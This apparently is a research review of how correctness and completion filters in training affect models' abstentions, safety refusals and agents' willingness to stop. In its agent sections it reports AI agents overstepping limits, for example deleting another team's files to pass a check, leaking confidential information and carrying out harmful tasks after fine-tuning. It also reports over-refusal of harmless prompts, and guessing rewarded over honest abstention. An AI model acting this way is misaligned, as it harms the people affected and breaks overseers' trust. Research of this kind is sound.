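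*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) studies response tuning, in which a base model trains on answers without seeing the prompts. It adds refusals with explanations to the answers from the Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA datasets, to test whether a model can learn when to refuse without training on the requests that were refused. The added refusals come from an existing safety dataset, so they aren't ones that the original teacher wrote and a filter removed.

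*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two versions of a model with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. One learned to refuse and the other learned to give as much help as it safely could, so the comparison isolates the style of the safe response.

Another possibility is that refusals work best when they come from a model similar to the student. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), two small reasoning models, Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5B student of R1, each wrote safety data for the other. The R1 student's average score for harmful responses fell by 14.3 points after training on Qwen's data. When Qwen trained on the R1 student's data, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. A refusal that is useful for one student can thus severely weaken another's reasoning, even when the two are similar in size.

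## What rewarding only correct answers does to "I don't know"

The responses that correctness filters check seldom include refusals but often include abstentions. Trivia and medical questions have reference answers, no model knows all of them, and a check against the reference always marks "I don't know" as wrong. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) told two models they could abstain on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 6.0% of them and Qwen2.5-7B on 32.5%. A correctness filter would discard all of those abstentions, so they are a cleaner test of what such filters do than refusals are.

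### When guessing pays

Ravikumar argues that training on outcomes selects against abstaining because of how it scores answers. Suppose a model's answer has probability *p* of being right. Answering then earns $p\,R_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{wrong}}$ on average, so abstaining pays only if *p* is below

$$p^* = \frac{R_{\text{abstain}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}{R_{\text{correct}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}$$

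If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so a model with a 1% chance of being right should still guess. If a wrong answer loses a point and an abstention earns nothing, the threshold rises to 50%. This threshold rule dates from 1970. Ravikumar objects that reinforcement learning for reasoning, like the best-known benchmarks, gives no credit for abstaining.

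Models respond to these scores roughly as the formula predicts. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Correct answers earned one point, wrong answers lost one, and the score for abstaining varied between runs. The thresholds below are calculated from those scores.

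| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining has no advantage over guessing in the first row, and neither model abstained. Granite answered about 47% of the questions correctly before training, and it abstained on most questions once the threshold passed that level. Qwen, which started at 67.5%, kept answering. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

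### Reasoning students on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* measures how often models abstain when they should. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some that nobody can answer, some with false premises and some that leave out essential information. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the maths questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary word problems.

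The main score is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A Llama model judges the responses and matched human labels 88% of the time. Recall alone would favour a model that always abstains, so the researchers also checked precision, which was generally high.

*AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek's 70B Llama student and the 32B Qwen model s1.1, with the instruct models they came from. Abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on maths and science questions, where the reasoning models often made up the missing information.

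Both models are distilled students, but their builders treated wrong answers differently. DeepSeek kept only correct answers in its reasoning data. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 questions for quality, difficulty and diversity, and deliberately allowed wrong answers. Only 53.6% of the answers in their first dataset were correct, rising to 63.0% in the later version used for s1.1.

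s1.1's training data wasn't filtered for correctness, so a correctness filter can't explain why it abstains less than Qwen. OpenThinker3 also lost a cautious behaviour without such a filter. s1.1 more likely abstains less because of the choice of questions. Its thousand hard problems, presumably almost all with an answer, gave it a lot of practice at answering and hardly any at abstaining.

The test may exaggerate the loss, because the researchers cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and forced a final answer. But when they raised s1.1's limit from 512 tokens to 4,096, its accuracy improved while its abstention stayed flat or fell, so the cut-off is probably not the main reason for the loss. The direction of the change also depends on the questions. Kini and colleagues found that a group of students including s1.1 declined far more questions about recent events than ordinary instruct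 models did.

Two pairs of models are a small sample. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruct versions from six model families, including an 8B Llama student of R1. The reasoning versions again did worse at abstaining relative to answering. Their developers used various training methods, so this result is stronger evidence for a general effect of reasoning training than for an effect of distillation or filtering.

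The Tülu 3 models help to separate the stages, because the Allen Institute released a checkpoint after each one. *AbstentionBench* reports these results mainly as charts:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** Abstention improved in most scenarios but dropped sharply on questions with missing context.
- **Preference training:** Abstention tended to improve further.
- **Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers:** Abstention fell.

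The last result fits Ravikumar's argument, since that stage rewarded correct maths answers and following instructions exactly. The gains from fine-tuning may be partly an artefact, because Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the 20 test datasets. The researchers suggest that the drop on prompts with missing context occurred because the fine-tuning data lacked such prompts, which again points to the choice of questions as a cause.

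### From reinforcement learning to filtered fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning and filtering treat abstentions similarly. In GRPO, the method most of these experiments use, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and training raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. If only correct answers earn points, a group with one correct response and seven abstentions trains the model to answer, as filtered data would. A group with no correct response has no effect on the model under either method.

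The difference is that fine-tuning never directly penalises the abstentions. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this may matter little. They trained both of their models on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions in several ways and tested them on other questions from the same dataset:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / abstained / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
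| None | 38.7% / 6.0% / 55.3% | 23.0% / 32.5% / 44.5% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 40.0% / 0.0% / 60.0% | 30.1% / 0.0% / 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning with uncertain questions relabelled "I don't know" | 24.8% / 56.8% / 18.4% | 9.3% / 87.4% / 3.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, points only for correct answers | 56.3% / 0.0% / 43.7% | 37.0% / 0.0% / 63.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, +1 correct, 0 abstained, −1 wrong | 34.9% / 53.6% / 11.5% | 11.9% / 83.0% / 5.1% |
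| KARL | 42.7% / 40.6% / 16.7% | 26.3% / 49.5% / 24.2% |

Fine-tuning on reference answers eliminated abstention as completely as reinforcement learning did. It also eliminated abstention on three datasets not used in training, including BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions on which Qwen had abstained 21.8% of the time. On Natural Questions, Qwen's correct answers rose by 7 points and its wrong answers by 25, so most of the lost abstentions became wrong answers.

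This is close to what a perfect correctness filter would produce, because every training answer is right and none is an abstention. But Gao and colleagues used the dataset's own answers instead of a teacher's, and they had one for every question, whereas a filter drops any question the teacher never gets right. They also didn't compare training on a teacher's filtered answers with training on the same teacher's unfiltered answers.

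The third row shows how much the training answers matter. It reports results for R-Tuning, an existing method that changes the training answer to "I don't know" wherever repeated sampling shows that the model is unsure. After this training, both models abstained on most questions and answered far fewer correctly.

The way an abstention disappears from the data also seems to matter. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which fine-tuning examples most influenced abstention in four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They selected 2.5% of the data and deleted those examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. They then retrained each model from the same starting point with the examples in the same order.

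Deleting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting their responses worked much better, raising abstention when the new responses abstained and lowering it when they encouraged answering.

A filter that drops a whole question deletes an example, while one that keeps only a lucky guess in effect rewrites the response. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that rewriting does more harm, and the arithmetic of selection implies the same. But not all the examples they selected were abstentions, and other abstentions probably remained in the rest of the data, so a filter that removed every abstention could have a larger effect than their deletions did.

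Rewarding correctness can even increase abstention if the training set includes unanswerable questions and counts abstaining on them as correct. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models on a set of questions, about 60% of them unanswerable, and rewarded only accuracy. The models abstained more often when they should, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about two points. A correctness filter would also keep appropriate abstentions if its reference answers included "unanswerable".

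### Giving credit for abstaining

For questions that do have an answer, the alternative is to change the scoring rule. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave a response one point unless it contradicted documents found on the web. "I don't know" doesn't contradict any document, so it got the same score as a correct answer.

In the formula, this puts the threshold at 100%, and a model trained only on the reward could abstain on everything. A separate penalty for moving too far from the original model prevents this. When the penalty was too weak, one model started giving very short, uninformative responses.

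With a suitable penalty, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions from PopQA, a trivia dataset, and on 27.5% of those from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The shares of correct answers here are calculated from the published rates:

| Dataset | Correct before → after | Wrong before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20% → 18% | 71% → 27% |
| GPQA | 49% → 44% | 50% → 28% |

The model avoided many wrong answers while giving up few correct ones. When the researchers told it to answer every question, it scored as well as before, so it hadn't forgotten anything.

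Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that sampled eight responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest share of correct claims. Fine-tuning the model on these responses barely changed the average rate of wrong answers on the two datasets, which went from 60.6% to 60.2%. This filter gave no particular credit for abstaining. The researchers didn't test the new rule as a filter for fine-tuning data.

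KARL scores abstentions according to whether the model seems to know the answer. The model loses a point for abstaining if at least one response in the group is correct, and gains a point if none is. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, this lowered Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions by 14 points and its rate of wrong answers by 27 points. Qwen's fell by 11 and 39 points. Training was much less stable with a fixed score of zero for abstaining, and in one run with small batches the model soon abstained on every question.

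None of these rules can reward an abstention that the model never writes. When Gao and colleagues ran the first stage of KARL's training with points only for correct answers, abstention fell to zero and the second stage couldn't bring it back. Jha and colleagues saw the same thing on a set of maths problems, where Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training and never afterwards. Fine-tuning it first on data in which 30% of the answers were "I don't know" raised abstention to 39% but lowered correct answers to 35%, compared with 66% without that step. A filter that accepts abstentions has the same limit, because it can only keep those the teacher writes.

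Training a model to abstain also doesn't guarantee that it will abstain on the right questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that supplies retrieved documents with each question, tested three models fine-tuned for abstention. All three abstained more often when they should have, but they also attempted fewer answerable questions. Abstain-R1, one of the three, abstained correctly 87.7% of the time and attempted 73.1% of the answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without this training, matched its abstention rate and attempted 78.7%. Abstain-R1's training didn't include retrieved documents, so the test was partly unfamiliar. Qwen3-8B did better in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%, so the questions it declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong.

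### Recovery from one example

A model that rarely abstains may still recognise when it should. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) restored much of Qwen3-4B's abstention with a single maths problem. The problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call whose rate drops after the 16th minute, but the initial rate is missing.

The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model with a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. The student got no instruction and wrote 32 responses to the problem at each of ten training steps. Each step moved its probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. Nobody told either copy that the problem was unanswerable. This form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, and it uses no correctness filter.

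| Qwen3-4B | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| Original, with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% |

The test questions covered maths, history and science. Training on a version with the missing rate restored left abstention at about its original level (45.8%), so the gain came from the missing information, not from the ten training steps alone.

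The original model's traces help explain why so little training was enough. On nearly four in five unanswerable questions, the model noted the problem in its trace, but in 42.7% of those cases it answered anyway. After training, that share fell to 4.5%. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations told answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training. *AbstentionBench* found a similar mismatch in the distilled students, whose traces expressed more uncertainty than their final answers.

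If correctness-filtered training works in the same way, it may teach a student to answer despite uncertainty without removing its ability to detect that uncertainty. The loss would then be easy to repair. But Li and Gu tested only Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the gain was much smaller in the 1.7B version, from 53.5% to 64.1%. The method also needs a model that already abstains more when given permission to.

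### Hedges inside correct answers

A filter that checks the final answer should keep answers with caveats, but a search found no experiment that counts the caveats in a teacher's answers before and after filtering, or that measures how often the student adds them afterwards. *AbstentionBench* doesn't measure caveats separately, because its judge can count an answer with a disclaimer as an abstention. Some of the 24% drop may therefore be lost caveats, but the published scores don't separate these from other abstentions.

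In the closest test, by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B wrote short biographies. Training with a reward that penalised any factual error cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). The researchers say the trained model sometimes admitted uncertainty about particular facts, but they don't report how often. It mostly left out doubtful claims rather than keeping them with a warning.

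The choice of judge may also matter. In the same study, a reward based on a language model's rating of overall quality slightly increased the share of false claims in long answers. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. A filter built on such a judge could favour confident, detailed answers over carefully qualified ones, though nobody in these studies tested that.

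### From abstentions to refusals

Findings on abstention only partly apply to refusals of harmful requests. A correctness filter discards abstentions and refusals in the same way. Luo and colleagues also report that rewriting examples changed both abstentions and safety refusals more than reweighting the examples did. This supports the idea that replacing a refusal with a compliant answer does more damage than dropping the prompt.

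But abstention and safety refusals can change separately. Li and Gu found that the training update from the payphone problem was almost unrelated to the update that would strengthen safety refusals (a cosine similarity of −0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). While abstention nearly doubled, refusals of harmful requests rose only from 93.8% to 98.4%, and the model still refused no harmless ones. The safety test had 128 prompts, so if half were harmful, the rise is three requests. A student that has stopped saying "I don't know" may therefore still refuse to help with a crime. Ravikumar recommends scoring the two behaviours separately, and *AbstentionBench* excludes safety prompts.

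A teacher's abstentions are also less useful to a student than its refusals. Both models should refuse to write a phishing email, but whether each should say "I don't know" depends on what it knows. A large teacher can correctly answer many questions that a small student can't, and imitating those answers may teach the student to guess. Even if a filter kept all the teacher's abstentions, the student would have too few, because they would reflect the limits of the teacher's knowledge rather than the student's.

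## What completion filters do to agents that should stop

Completion filters are most likely to replace cautious runs with harmful ones in agent training, where an agent can often pass the test by doing something it had no right to do.

### How a run passes or fails

An agent's training example is a run, which records the instruction, every command or click the teacher made, and what the computer returned each time. Builders usually keep only the runs that solved their task. Slinko and colleagues argue that this is necessary because a student trained on failed runs learns to imitate the mistakes.

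Suppose the instruction is to get a nightly backup working again on a server with a full disk. The test checks whether a new backup file exists at the end. The teacher discovers that another team's video recordings take up most of the disk. It could respond in several ways:

| What the teacher does | New backup file? | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the recordings and runs the backup | Yes | Keeps the run |
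| Asks whether it may delete the recordings, and waits | No | Drops the run |
| Reports that the disk is full of files it has no right to move | No | Drops the run |
| Declines to delete another team's work | No | Drops the run |
| Mistypes the backup folder's name and gives up | No | Drops the run |

The test checks only the disk, so the three careful runs get the same result as the typing mistake. As with the password request, a single harmful attempt can become the student's only example. A builder could avoid part of the problem by simulating a user who answers questions, because the second run could then continue and pass.

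Some builders allow for training examples in which the agent is right to stop. *EvoCUA* (2026), a recipe for agents that operate a desktop computer, trains on successful runs but includes some infeasible tasks. For those, the builders keep the teacher's reasoning and its final action, which declares the task a failure, and delete the steps in between. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) instructs its filtering model that an "honest stopping point at an unresolved obstacle" may still be a useful example.

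Some teachers, however, produce no refusals for a completion filter to remove. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with ordinary tools on the harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a safety benchmark for agents. Neither model refused any of them. Adding a refusal tool and a safety-reasoning step made both models so much more cautious that they also refused 19% and 24% of the harmless tasks. Newer teachers may refuse more readily.

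### Whether the filter makes agents more capable

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) contains the strongest evidence for filtering. The researchers made long programming tasks from chains of up to five related code changes in public software projects. GLM-4.6, an open model, attempted the tasks and scored each of its results from 0 to 1 against the real developers' code. It could revise its work up to three times, and the researchers discarded any run that still scored below 0.8. They then trained GLM-4.6 on its own runs, using 1,181 samples with the filter and 1,181 without it.

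| Model | Average of five benchmarks | SWE-bench (software repairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original GLM-4.6 | 0.405 | 0.608 |
| Trained on unfiltered runs | 0.205 | 0.090 |
| Trained on filtered runs | 0.421 | 0.618 |

The filter mainly helped by protecting the model from bad data. Training without it halved the model's average score and left the model almost unable to repair software. Training with it raised the average only slightly above the original, and lowered the score on two of the five benchmarks.

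That is still a good reason to use it, and the equal sample sizes make the comparison convincing. But missing functionality counts as an error under the grading instructions, so an agent that stopped to ask a question would probably score badly. The judge must also look for security vulnerabilities, so this filter could reject some harmful work that a simple test would accept. The researchers measured only capability, so the effect on safety is unknown.

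The Nvidia researchers behind *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* got the opposite result. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher and Qwen3-8B as the student, and tested the student on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. For the tasks they had generated themselves, they compared all the runs with only the finished ones and only those that passed their tests:

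| Training runs | Number of runs | Terminal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 264,207 | 12.4% |
| Finished runs only | 104,603 | 6.7% |
| Runs that passed their tests | 83,448 | 5.1% |

The filters discarded 60% and 68% of the data, so some of the drop may come from having fewer examples. But size is unlikely to be the only reason, because training on one unfiltered part of the dataset, with 139,841 runs, gave the same 12.4% score as training on the whole. The researchers suggest that failed runs show the student realistic errors and how to recover from them. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) also warns that keeping only successful runs can remove the steps that teach an agent to diagnose a problem.

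They also tried dropping unfinished runs from a second dataset, which they had adapted from existing maths, coding and software-repair problems. This removed 13% of the runs and changed the score from 9.7% to 8.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

The two studies' results may differ because their students had different things to learn. GLM-4.6 was imitating itself, so it could learn little from its failed runs except its own mistakes. Qwen3-8B started at 2.5% on Terminal-Bench, while its teacher scored 38.2%, so even the teacher's failures probably contained many steps that the student couldn't yet manage.

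Builders can also filter training runs by how the agent worked instead of by its result. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trained an agent to fine-tune other models. Filtering its training runs by behaviour gave an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for filtering by outcome. But the outcome filter improved results in eight of 12 settings, against seven for the behaviour filter, so neither was clearly better. For some pipelines, then, a builder could keep runs that stop early without making the student less capable.

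### Refusals after ordinary agent training

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on harmless agent tasks makes a model less safe. They fine-tuned three open chat models to navigate websites and, separately, to solve tasks by writing and running code. They also trained two closed models on the code tasks.

The researchers tested web agents' skills on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks such as searching a forum or updating an account. To test these agents' safety, they built a set of imitation websites called WebDojo and used 63 of its harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse. They tested code agents' skills on MINT-ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through code, and their safety on RedCode-Exec, with 2,085 risky requests such as deleting a critical system file.

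Each cell shows the rate before and after fine-tuning:

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: Llama-3.1-8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Web: GLM-4-9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Web: Qwen2.5-7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Code: Llama-3.1-8B | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| Code: GLM-4-9B | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
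| Code: Qwen2.5-7B | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| Code: GPT-4o-mini | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Code: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

All eight agents carried out more harmful tasks after training. Six refused less often, while the GLM and Qwen web agents refused slightly more often.

Better skills explain much of the increase in harm. Before training, the Qwen web agent completed nine of the 63 harmful tasks and refused two, so it must have failed at most of the others. Afterwards it completed 36, even though its refusals also rose, to eight. The Llama web agent's refusal rate fell by 24 points, but its completion rate on harmful tasks rose by 38 points, so the lost refusals can't explain the whole increase.

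The web agents' instructions may also have kept refusals low throughout. They tell the agent to "try your best not to reject user's demand".

The code agents' training data, from *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), had been through a success filter. The paper started with successful runs by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude models and kept only those with more than two turns, which would also exclude an immediate refusal. It favoured runs in which the agent hit an error and then fixed it, which may teach a student to push past obstacles. But the tasks were web searches, maths, programming, questions about tables and simulated housework. A teacher would have had almost nothing dangerous to refuse, so the filter can't have removed many refusals of harmful requests.

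Hahm and colleagues took their web data from an earlier project called WebRL. It is unclear whether anyone filtered that data for success, or whether a teacher model wrote it. The training runs that *VisualAgentBench* (2024) provides for WebArena-Lite came from hand-written scripts. If the WebRL data derives from those runs, it never contained a teacher's refusals.

Hahm and colleagues found a more direct reason for the lost refusals in how responses begin. Before training, all of Llama's refusals on WebDojo began with "I cannot". Afterwards, it strongly favoured opening with an action. When the researchers forced the trained web agent to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful task, though its success on ordinary tasks fell from 22% to 10%. The model could evidently still refuse but had learned to start work immediately. Failed runs usually open with an action too, so training on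 unfiltered data would probably teach the same habit, and an agent can therefore lose refusals even when no filter removes them, as with harmless chat data.

### Leaking after training on completed runs

Filters that remove harmful steps are not a reliable safeguard. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 synthetic runs in which an agent does something harmful to finish an ordinary task. In one, an agent analysing student coursework finds that a printer-monitoring program is using the processor and lowers that program's priority. Dixit then made a second dataset by having Gemini delete the harmful steps, and generated other runs that were benign from the start.

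Dixit fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on each dataset and ran a test from Anthropic 1,000 times to see how often the model leaked confidential information:

| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Runs with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same runs with harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Benign runs written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Benign runs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
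| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the instructions to write harmful runs influenced the whole run, including steps that look harmless.

Another possibility, which Dixit didn't test, arises from the filter's instructions. Gemini was instructed to remove permission checks and resource checks along with the harmful commands, but to leave the agent's list of available tools unchanged. The filtered runs may therefore show an agent that has the tools to check its permissions and never does. The benign runs don't include such checks either, but the instructions for generating them included no request for tools that perform the checks.

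The experiment gives little reason to blame completion filters. Dixit's instructions required every run to end in success, in both the benign and harmful datasets, so a filter would have had no justified stops to remove. Leaking still ranged from 11.0% to 24.9% across these datasets, and something other than completion must explain that variation. The threefold increase after Gemini's benign runs is also a reason not to assume that data is safe because it contains no harmful actions.

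The results cover one student model and a single test prompt for leaking. The fine-tuned models showed no scheming in separate tests, so the damage may be narrow.

### The closest tests of a completion filter

A search found no study that isolates the effect of a completion filter on an agent's safety. *daVinci-Agency* and the Nvidia paper report only the capabilities of students trained with and without such a filter.

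Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, measured safety after success filtering, but without an unfiltered student for comparison. Yu trained Qwen3-8B on its own successful runs and tested it on tasks with malicious instructions hidden in web pages or messages. The share of runs that broke a written security policy fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. Requiring the training runs to obey the policy as well lowered the share only slightly further, to 28.8%, because most successful runs already obeyed it. But in these tests a safe agent can often ignore the malicious instruction and finish the user's task, so a success filter keeps many good examples. The backup task is different because the right response is to stop.

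In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case. They trained Qwen3.5-9B as a computer-use agent on different mixtures of ordinary runs, runs in which the agent avoids a hazard and still finishes the task, and refusals of harmful tasks. They measured ability on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and safety on OS-BLIND, where the instruction looks harmless but carrying it out can cause harm.

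| Training data | Tasks completed (OSWorld) | Harm avoided (OS-BLIND) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary runs and hazards avoided | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary runs, hazards avoided and refusals | 49.7% | 66.3% |

A completion filter would keep the ordinary runs and the runs that avoid a hazard but drop the refusals. The 53-point gap between the last two rows therefore roughly indicates how much safety a builder could lose by applying such a filter to this mixture. Including the refusals lowered task completion by 3.5 points.

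The gap does not measure the effect of the filter itself. Kang and colleagues added harmful tasks specifically to collect refusals, and leaving them out removes the harmful prompts along with the responses. A filter that replaced each refusal with a harmful completed run could do more damage. In a typical agent dataset, which has few harmful tasks, a filter would have far fewer refusals to remove.

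## What happens when the filter is built to keep refusals

A builder who wants to keep the teacher's good refusals first decides whether each prompt is harmful, then applies a check that suits it instead of using the same check for every answer.

### Labelling the prompt first

A refusal-preserving filter handles each prompt as follows:

1. Label the prompt harmful or harmless, using a classifier or labels that came with the dataset.
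2. Draw one or more answers from the teacher.
3. If the prompt is harmful, keep only refusals.
4. If it is harmless, keep only answers that pass the ordinary check, such as matching a reference answer.
5. If no answer passes, draw again, rewrite an answer or drop the prompt.

In symbols, let *h(x)* be 1 if the label is "harmful" and 0 otherwise, *R* be 1 if the answer is a refusal, and *C* be 1 if it passes the ordinary check. Then

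$$\text{accept}(x,y) = h(x)\,R(x,y) + (1-h(x))\,C(x,y)$$

An ordinary filter uses *C* for every prompt.

The result for Heidi's wall doesn't change, because the prompt is harmless and the seven answers of 1/5 still pass. But the filter reverses the result for the request to write a program that steals a stranger's passwords, keeping the six refusals and removing the two working programs.

A borderline prompt might ask for a program that exports the saved passwords from a browser, without saying whose browser it is. Suppose the teacher refuses three times and writes five working programs. If the prompt is labeled "harmless", the filter keeps the five programs, and if it is labeled "harmful", the filter keeps the three refusals. Either way, the data no longer shows that the teacher both refused and complied. A builder could add a third label that lets a clarifying question pass, much as a label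 for unanswerable questions would let "I don't know" pass.

### Errors in the label

If the classifier mistakes a harmful prompt for a harmless one, only compliant answers can pass the filter. If it makes the opposite mistake, only refusals can pass, which teaches the student model to refuse harmless prompts.

The table shows the results for an invented set of 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. The teacher refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. The example assumes that draws are independent and that every compliant answer passes the ordinary check.

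| Prompts in the filtered data | Ordinary filter, 1 draw | Ordinary filter, 16 draws | Refusal-preserving filter, 1 draw | Refusal-preserving filter, 16 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with refusals | 0 | 0 | 855 | 950 |
| Harmful, with compliant answers | 100 | 815 | 5 | 41 |
| Harmless, with refusals | 0 | 0 | 4 | 55 |

Even an imperfect label removes 95% of the harmful compliance, but it also lets through refusals to a few harmless prompts, which the ordinary filter never does. Drawing more answers per prompt makes both kinds of label error more damaging, because the teacher has more chances to produce the answer that the wrong label requires. If the builder also tells the teacher to refuse everything labelled harmful, nearly all of the 200 harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful could end up with refusals. In practice, the classifier and the teacher may also make mistakes on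 the same prompts, since both can miss a cleverly disguised harmful request.

Some label errors come from the definition of harm. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They point out that Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, covers elections only as false information about voting systems and procedures, so it would let most requests for manipulation through. Their own boundary is also debatable. They would have the model answer a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy but refuse to argue that its enforcement was malicious, which many people would call ordinary political opinion.

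The filter also has to identify refusals, and Larsen's two judges sometimes disagreed on whether a response was one. A simple refusal check would also accept the wavering traces and elaborate boundary responses that made poor training data in earlier experiments.

### How much the rule contributes

In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a rule of this kind on two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models, one of them DeepSeek's Qwen student. Each model wrote its own training answers to 5,000 requests from WildJailbreak and 1,000 general ones, with a list of safety rules in its instructions. The researchers started some answers with part of an unsafe trace, so the model had to correct itself. If it still failed to refuse a harmful request, they told it the request was harmful and had it try again. The WildGuard classifier then kept refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to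 harmless ones. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the answers that were kept, then repeated the cycle using the improved model to write the answers.

After two rounds, the DeepSeek student's share of safe responses on six jailbreak benchmarks had risen from 22% to 94%. Its average score on maths and knowledge tests fell only slightly, from 91.0 to 90.6. It refused 11.6% of harmless prompts on two over-refusal tests, and 15.9% when the researchers left out the rules about being helpful.

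The experiments don't show whether the acceptance rule caused these gains. The starting model had seen few harmful prompts during distillation, so the new prompts alone could have changed its behaviour. Wu and colleagues tested versions without the extra hints, the unsafe openings and the helpfulness rules, but didn't test a different acceptance rule. Fine-tuning on answers that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote under the same safety rules did almost as well (93%), so a good set of answers may matter more than the cycle that produced it.

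*ThinkSafe* has a simpler design, in which the student also writes its own safety data. The researchers added an instruction to each harmful prompt, telling the student that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They left harmless prompts unchanged. Llama Guard 3 then removed any response it judged unsafe, and the student trained on the rest without the added instruction. The filter did not check whether answers to harmless prompts were correct.

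The method cut Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench from 38.21% to 9.63%, while its average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.47% to 77.18%. Its refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts also rose, from 0.8% to 2.8%.

The filter itself discarded only 0.35% of Qwen3-4B's responses to harmful prompts, because the instruction had already produced refusals almost every time. For DeepSeek's 1.5B model, the weakest student tested, it discarded 12.9%.

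Adding harmful prompts and a safety filter was not enough without the instruction. The researchers tested this by drawing five ordinary responses to each prompt and keeping the prompt only if all five were safe. For Qwen3-8B, the average of three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate rose from 19.6% before training to 21.3% afterwards, compared with 4.5% after training with the full method.

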